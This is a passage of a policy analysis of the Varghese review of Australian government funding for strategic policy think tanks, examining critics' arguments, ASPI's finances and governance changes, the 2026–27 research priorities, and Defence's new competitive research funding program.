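Laurenceson, writing while the review was under way, was most concerned about money. ASPI had an annual budget of $14.3 million, the largest among 20 bodies catalogued by the Development Intelligence Lab, a smaller think tank. In 2023 the Department of Home Affairs also lent ASPI a deputy secretary and kept paying his $460,000 salary. Laurenceson argued that taxpayers got too narrow a range of opinion for their money. He contrasted ASPI with the Lowy Institute, which employs Sam Roggeveen, a security analyst who disagrees with his own director about how closely Australia should tie its forces to America's.

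Laurenceson's institute competes for attention in the same debate, and has had to defend its own early funding from a Chinese businessman, which he says ended in 2016. His point about dissent is still good, and Bassi's reply that ASPI is a "national security research institute" does not answer it, because Roggeveen works on national security too. But Laurenceson wanted competition and more voices, not ASPI's closure, and Varghese's proposed tender would offer at least the competition.

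Curran went further, arguing that ASPI had strayed far from its charter and had worked "hand in glove" with Scott Morrison's government to use China in domestic politics. Graham called this baseless and noted that Curran offered no evidence, and the column contains none. The complaint about the charter is also weak on subject matter, because the charter covers major strategic questions as well as defence, and China is surely one. It is fairer to ask whether ASPI has been partisan, but that criticism needs examples. Curran is a senior fellow at the United States Studies Centre, which depends on the same kind of federal funding as ASPI.

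In the column, Curran asked Varghese why advocates of restraint towards China attract so little direct government funding. Part of Varghese's answer was that "ASPI is seen as in the advocacy more than the research space" and that the public perceives it as quite ideological. In the report he had largely confined his own criticism to Jennings's columns, but here he described the reputation of the whole institute, and in harsher terms. He did not say that he shared this perception, but ASPI's defenders could reasonably wonder how much it had influenced his advice.

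Michael McKinley, an emeritus scholar at the Australian National University, was disappointed for nearly the opposite reason to Jennings. In *The Varghese review of funding for strategic policy work*, published in Pearls and Irritations, he welcomed the changes to ASPI as overdue but thought Varghese far too gentle with everyone. Varghese had not listed the many benefits he said the system delivered, and had no method for showing that the $40 million a year was well spent. McKinley asked why government should fund some of these bodies at all, and considered it preposterous to expect unvarnished truth from organisations that depend on governments and arms companies. Bassi feared that the new rules would make think tanks compliant, but McKinley thought the old rules had already done so.

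### The technology work

The argument that the review threatened ASPI's technology research is weaker than the argument that it threatened the institute's China work in general. Varghese called ASPI's cyber security work influential and did not propose to restrict it. His chapter on ASPI does not mention the Critical Technology Tracker, the institute's best-known technology product, which at the time ranked countries' research performance in 64 fields.

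The omission means the Tracker receives neither praise nor criticism, and its funding suggests no official hostility to the subject. According to ASPI's *Funding & Team* (2026), the US State Department, the American Special Competitive Studies Project and the Australian government paid for its first version, from 2022 to 2024. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which later commissioned Varghese, had funded a smaller project in 2021 that helped to shape the Tracker.

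Jennings came closest to naming technology work at risk. He listed ASPI's case against letting Chinese companies bid for Australia's 5G network and its research on Chinese cyber espionage, and said officials would have vetoed ASPI's China analysis if they could have. But these were past projects, and he did not show how any recommendation would have stopped them. Bassi's examples of research that ministers might block were China's "political and hybrid warfare" and its military modernisation. Both could include technology, but he did not identify a project. McKinley complained that he could find no mention of artificial intelligence in the document, but he was concerned about research integrity and plagiarism, not ASPI's research.

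ASPI's technology work could still suffer indirectly if the institute lost its operating funding in a tender. Project grants pay for particular studies, but a database that needs regular updates also needs permanent staff, who would be hard to keep without operating funding. ASPI moved its data products to paid subscriptions in 2025, which it says allowed it to assign permanent analysts to them. ASPI's *Our Reports* records that it added ten technologies to the Tracker in December 2025, bringing the total to 74. A further update followed, and The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* still reported that China was moving towards a monopolistic position in most of the major fields.

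## How were the recommendations carried out, and what did they mean for ASPI's funding?

The government has carried out the funding recommendations more visibly than the governance ones. Public money for ASPI's Washington office stopped on schedule in June 2025, and in September 2026 Defence opened the competition that will replace ASPI's core grant, which ends on 30 June 2027. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's June 2026 statement, *2026–27 government priorities for strategic policy research*, said that most of the response to the review was in place but did not list what remained.

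| Recommendation | Latest known position |
|---|---|
| 2. Annual research priorities | Ministers agreed the first list, which came out on 11 June 2026 |
| 3. Existing funding continues to June 2027 | Defence extended ASPI's core grant by two years and increased it |
| 4. Five-year competitive operating funding | Applications closed on 30 September 2026; no recipients named by late November |
| 10. Government observer on the board | A condition of the new Defence funding; unclear whether ASPI has one yet |
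| 11. New ASPI Council | The old appointment system still applied in October 2025; no later change is known |
| 12. Deductible gift recipient status | ASPI was applying in October 2025 and did not yet have approval |
| 13. End of Washington funding | Funding ended on 30 June 2025 |

### Washington after the grant

Defence gave the Washington office $2.5 million for 2024–25, its last year of public support. ASPI had six staff there when that funding ended. Varghese had left open the possibility of a privately funded office. Four months after the funding ended, ASPI's directors wrote that they expected to maintain "steady research outputs and activities" in both Canberra and Washington. ASPI's *2025-26 Corporate Plan* (2025) also listed the Washington office as an opportunity.

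ASPI USA, an American charity that ASPI set up in 2023 and controls, was the obvious way to replace the money, but ASPI's consolidated accounts for 2024–25, which include ASPI USA, show only $1,050 in donations. The corporate plan describes ASPI USA as a research organisation in its own right, while the annual report describes it as purely a vehicle for raising tax-deductible American donations, with no employees or operating assets. The annual report's description fits the accounts better.

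It is less clear what happened to the office after 2025. ASPI's *2023-24 Annual Report* (2024) listed a Washington telephone number beside the Canberra one, and the next year's report dropped it. As of June 2025, ASPI had no lease payments due on either office beyond the next 12 months. By November 2026, the list of programs on ASPI's website, shown on the page for its *Strategy meets reality* (2026), had no Washington entry. This suggests a smaller presence in Washington or none, but ASPI could also have moved the work into other programs.

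### The Council, the observer and tax-deductible gifts

The Council's membership changed in 2025, though not in the way Varghese proposed. Jane Halton, a former head of the finance and health departments, and David Feeney, a former Labor parliamentary secretary for defence, joined on 6 March. John Anderson and Michael Keenan, both former Coalition ministers, left on 7 July. Anderson had threatened to resign over the review but served out his term.

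The ASPI directors' report of 29 October 2025 lists no replacements. The Council therefore had four outside members, plus Justin Bassi as executive director. Two of the four, Feeney and Gai Brodtmann (the chair), had been Labor members of parliament, and no former Coalition politician remained. ASPI wrote that the Council included a nominee of the Leader of the Opposition, but its member biographies don't identify one.

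The vacancies may have been temporary, but the opposition's two promised nominees should guard against this kind of imbalance. In October 2025 ASPI still said that the Minister for Defence appointed everyone. It said it was working with the minister and his department to implement the review "appropriately". It is unclear whether the government has since amended ASPI's constitution.

Under guidance from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the board observer is to advise on government priorities when the board asks and to "ensure value for money". The advisory role is narrower than the interference Bassi feared. It is hard to see how an observer with no part in decisions could ensure value for money, and the guidance does not explain this. The department that funds a think tank may also ask it to disclose its corporate, philanthropic and foreign funding, which ASPI already publishes.

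### ASPI's income before and after the review

ASPI's public tone softened during 2025. In December 2024, Bassi had warned that the review would undermine think tanks' independence. In the annual report published in October 2025, he and Brodtmann wrote that ASPI had "embraced this process", and that the review had "validated the essential role" of independent think tanks while presenting some funding challenges. That month ASPI also appeared, for what it believed was the first time, at Senate estimates, the hearings where senators question public bodies about spending. Bassi's (2025) opening statement, in *As instability grows, ASPI's work is more important than ever*, did not mention the review.

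This is weak evidence that Bassi had changed his mind, because the annual report is addressed to the defence minister, Richard Marles, who oversees ASPI and whose department supplies its largest grant. The report's financial pages are less positive and list the review among the causes of a $1.7 million deficit.

| Income and result ($m) | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence core grant, Canberra | 4.00 | 4.00 |
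| Defence grant, Washington | 0 | 2.50 |
| Contracts with customers | 3.20 | 2.14 |
| Sponsorship | 4.13 | 4.98 |
| Events | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Interest and other | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Total income | 12.18 | 14.31 |
| Deficit | 2.63 | 1.72 |

The accounts give only limited support to that explanation. ASPI ran a larger deficit the year before, when Varghese had not yet reported. The directors wrote that uncertainty over the review delayed and reduced sponsorship in the first half of 2024–25, but the government published the review only in the last fortnight of that half, though rumours could have put sponsors off earlier. Sponsorship rose by about a fifth over the whole year. That figure is a rough guide, because ASPI records sponsorship when the money arrives, and the year's receipts included a partnership fee from the Department of Home Affairs for 2026. Sponsors may have committed late, but the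 accounts show no fall in the annual total.

The directors' other explanations are easier to accept. Defence had not raised the Canberra grant since 2018, while wages, travel and other costs had gone up. ASPI's spending grew from $14.8 million to $16.1 million in one year.

ASPI still depended on the federal government for most of its income in 2024–25, receiving $9.5 million, or 66 per cent of the total, compared with about 57 per cent in the 2023 financial year. Most of the increase came from the final Washington grant. The federal money included $3 million for projects, training and events, of which Defence paid nearly $1 million. Foreign governments supplied 10 per cent of ASPI's income, companies outside the defence industry 7.8 per cent, universities and civil society 4.7 per cent, state, territory and local governments 3.7 per cent, and defence companies 2.8 per cent.

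ASPI also lost American money that year, for reasons unrelated to Varghese. In January 2025 the Trump administration froze foreign aid, and the US State Department's payments to ASPI fell sharply. The payments still totalled about $790,000 for the year, more than half of what ASPI received from foreign governments, and paid for work on persuasive technology, the theft of intellectual property by hacking, and data research. Capital Brief's *ASPI suspends China research as Trump's cuts bite* reported that the freeze had forced ASPI to suspend some of its research on China. Saving Seafood (2025), a fishing industry news site citing the Wall Street Journal, put the loss at about US$1.2 million. It named the US Agency for International Development as the funder, whereas ASPI and Capital Brief named the State Department.

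A US government decision caused the clearest interruption to ASPI's work on China in 2025, although critics of the review had warned that the Australian government would weaken that work.

For 2025–26 Defence raised the Canberra grant to $4.8 million, but ASPI's total core support still fell by $1.7 million because the Washington grant had ended. Its net assets dropped from $5.4 million in mid-2023 to $1.1 million in mid-2025, and another deficit the size of the last one would exceed what remains. ASPI decided against a five-year extension of its Canberra lease and sought a shorter one, noting that its core grant ends in June 2027.

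The ASPI corporate plan assumes no core funding from Defence after that date. ASPI nonetheless aims to increase its total income by 5 per cent a year, and to raise the share from "non-government" sources from 55 per cent to 90 per cent by 2028–29. The 55 per cent figure makes sense only if ASPI counted everything except Defence's core grants as non-government, including project money from federal departments. On that definition, the share would reach 100 per cent when the core grant ended. In the ordinary sense, non-government income was about 20 per cent of the total in 2024–25, and ASPI would have to increase it more than fivefold to meet both targets. Tax-deductible status would help, but probably not enough to produce an increase that large.

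### The first research priorities

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *2026-27 priorities for government funding of strategic policy research* sets out five priorities of equal importance:

- a democratic, diverse and cohesive Australia;
- a stable and prosperous Indo-Pacific;
- a strong, prosperous and resilient economy;
- Australia's national defence;
- resilience and responsiveness to other threats, including climate and environmental ones.

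None of them mentions China, but the first covers foreign interference and information manipulation, the second refers to "intensifying strategic competition", and the third includes cyber security and critical and emerging technology. Much of ASPI's existing research would fit, as would a study of the Chinese military's modernisation, which Bassi gave as an example of work that ministers might prefer not to fund.

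The list covers social cohesion, trade, climate, cyber security and defence, so it rules out very little. This makes it hard to use against a particular subject, at least in its first year, but also less useful as the guide for researchers that Varghese wanted.

The accompanying text is stricter than the list. It describes an "unencumbered sector" as essential, but also calls for research to be "solutions-focused" and for think tanks to produce work that "supports the Australian Government in maintaining strong and deep relationships" with strategic partners. A researcher who concluded that one of those relationships was a mistake would provide contestability, but not that support.

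In separate principles for commissioning research, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet tells departments to invite short pitches, shortlist them, and refine the proposals with the researchers. This is the co-design Bassi objected to. According to the same document, departments "should be more directive in assigning specific tasks", which would be a poor rule for operating funding.

### The Defence Strategic Policy Research Program

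The Department of Defence (2026) opened the new program on 4 September, presenting it as a guaranteed, long-term source of funding for new and existing institutions. Applicants at first had 19 days to apply, but Defence later extended the deadline by a week. The announcement valued the program at $59 million, while the program's official page, *Defence Strategic Policy Research Program*, gives the more exact figure of $58.3 million, to cover running costs from 2027–28 to 2031–32.

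The process works as follows:

1. An organisation must show that it is eligible. Most government bodies are not, but Commonwealth companies such as ASPI are. A university centre can apply in its own right.
2. It must give a government observer a place on its board and provide a skills matrix for board positions. A university centre can put the observer on its own advisory board instead of the university's governing body.
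3. Most of its normal work must serve the annual research priorities, viewed "through a Defence lens". A defence program inside an organisation with wider interests is not enough, though an applicant can promise to reach a majority during the grant.
4. It says how much money it wants and what it would deliver. It must also explain what would happen if it received only 75 or 50 per cent of that sum.
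5. Officials assess the eligible applications, and a body called the Strategic Policy Committee makes recommendations. The Minister for Defence then decides.
6. Each successful organisation negotiates an agreement, reports against milestones, and submits a plan every year showing how its work fits the latest priorities. Defence assesses and approves the plan.

The third step conflicts with the government's own guidance, which says the priorities are not meant to be funding criteria. The guidance lets departments set their own conditions, but Defence has turned the priorities into an eligibility test for the operating money on which ASPI depends. Defence has not said how it will measure a majority. When an applicant asked whether it would count staff time, spending, income or publications, Defence repeated the rule. ASPI should be able to pass, given how much of its work concerns defence,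 but the vague rule leaves a good deal to officials' judgement.

The yearly plan may matter more, because it weakens the main advantage of operating funding. The money may last five years, but Defence will approve the work one year at a time, against a list that ministers can change annually. ASPI's present grant already pays for some research on subjects it and Defence agree on, but the new rule goes further by requiring the plan to follow priorities set elsewhere in government. A cautious institute might well leave an awkward subject out of its plan before Defence could object.

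Varghese wanted several department heads to assess the bids, but Defence has given the decision to its own minister. This has some merit, because a minister answers to parliament and officials must advise him in writing which applications meet the criteria. But ASPI's main subjects include the minister's budget and purchases, and he would be choosing which of his critics to fund.

The minister has kept the larger and more sensitive decision for himself, but the Department of Defence's secretary, a public servant, awards its smaller project grants. According to the department's *2026 Strategic Policy Grants Program announcement* (2026), the secretary awarded that year's 15 grants from a record 199 applications.

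The new program is worth about $11.7 million a year, compared with the roughly $11.1 million a year the government spent on operating funding between 2019 and 2023. Any eligible body with a strong enough focus on defence can apply, whereas the earlier money went to four organisations that had not competed for it. The new funding has to last until 2032, by which time inflation will probably have outweighed the small increase.

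Lim's guests on the October 2026 podcast about contestability were Bridi Rice, founder of the Development Intelligence Lab, and John Kunkel, a former chief of staff to Scott Morrison. They also discussed Australia's shortage of philanthropy and whether to pay for lasting expertise or buy particular reports. Defence tries to do both through its program, paying salaries and rent and asking for deliverables and milestones in return.

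It is not publicly known whether ASPI applied, though it has no obvious substitute for the core grant. A single award has no upper limit, so one organisation could in theory receive the whole pool. To keep receiving $4.8 million a year, ASPI would need about 41 per cent of the pool, slightly less than its share of operating funding in the years Varghese examined.
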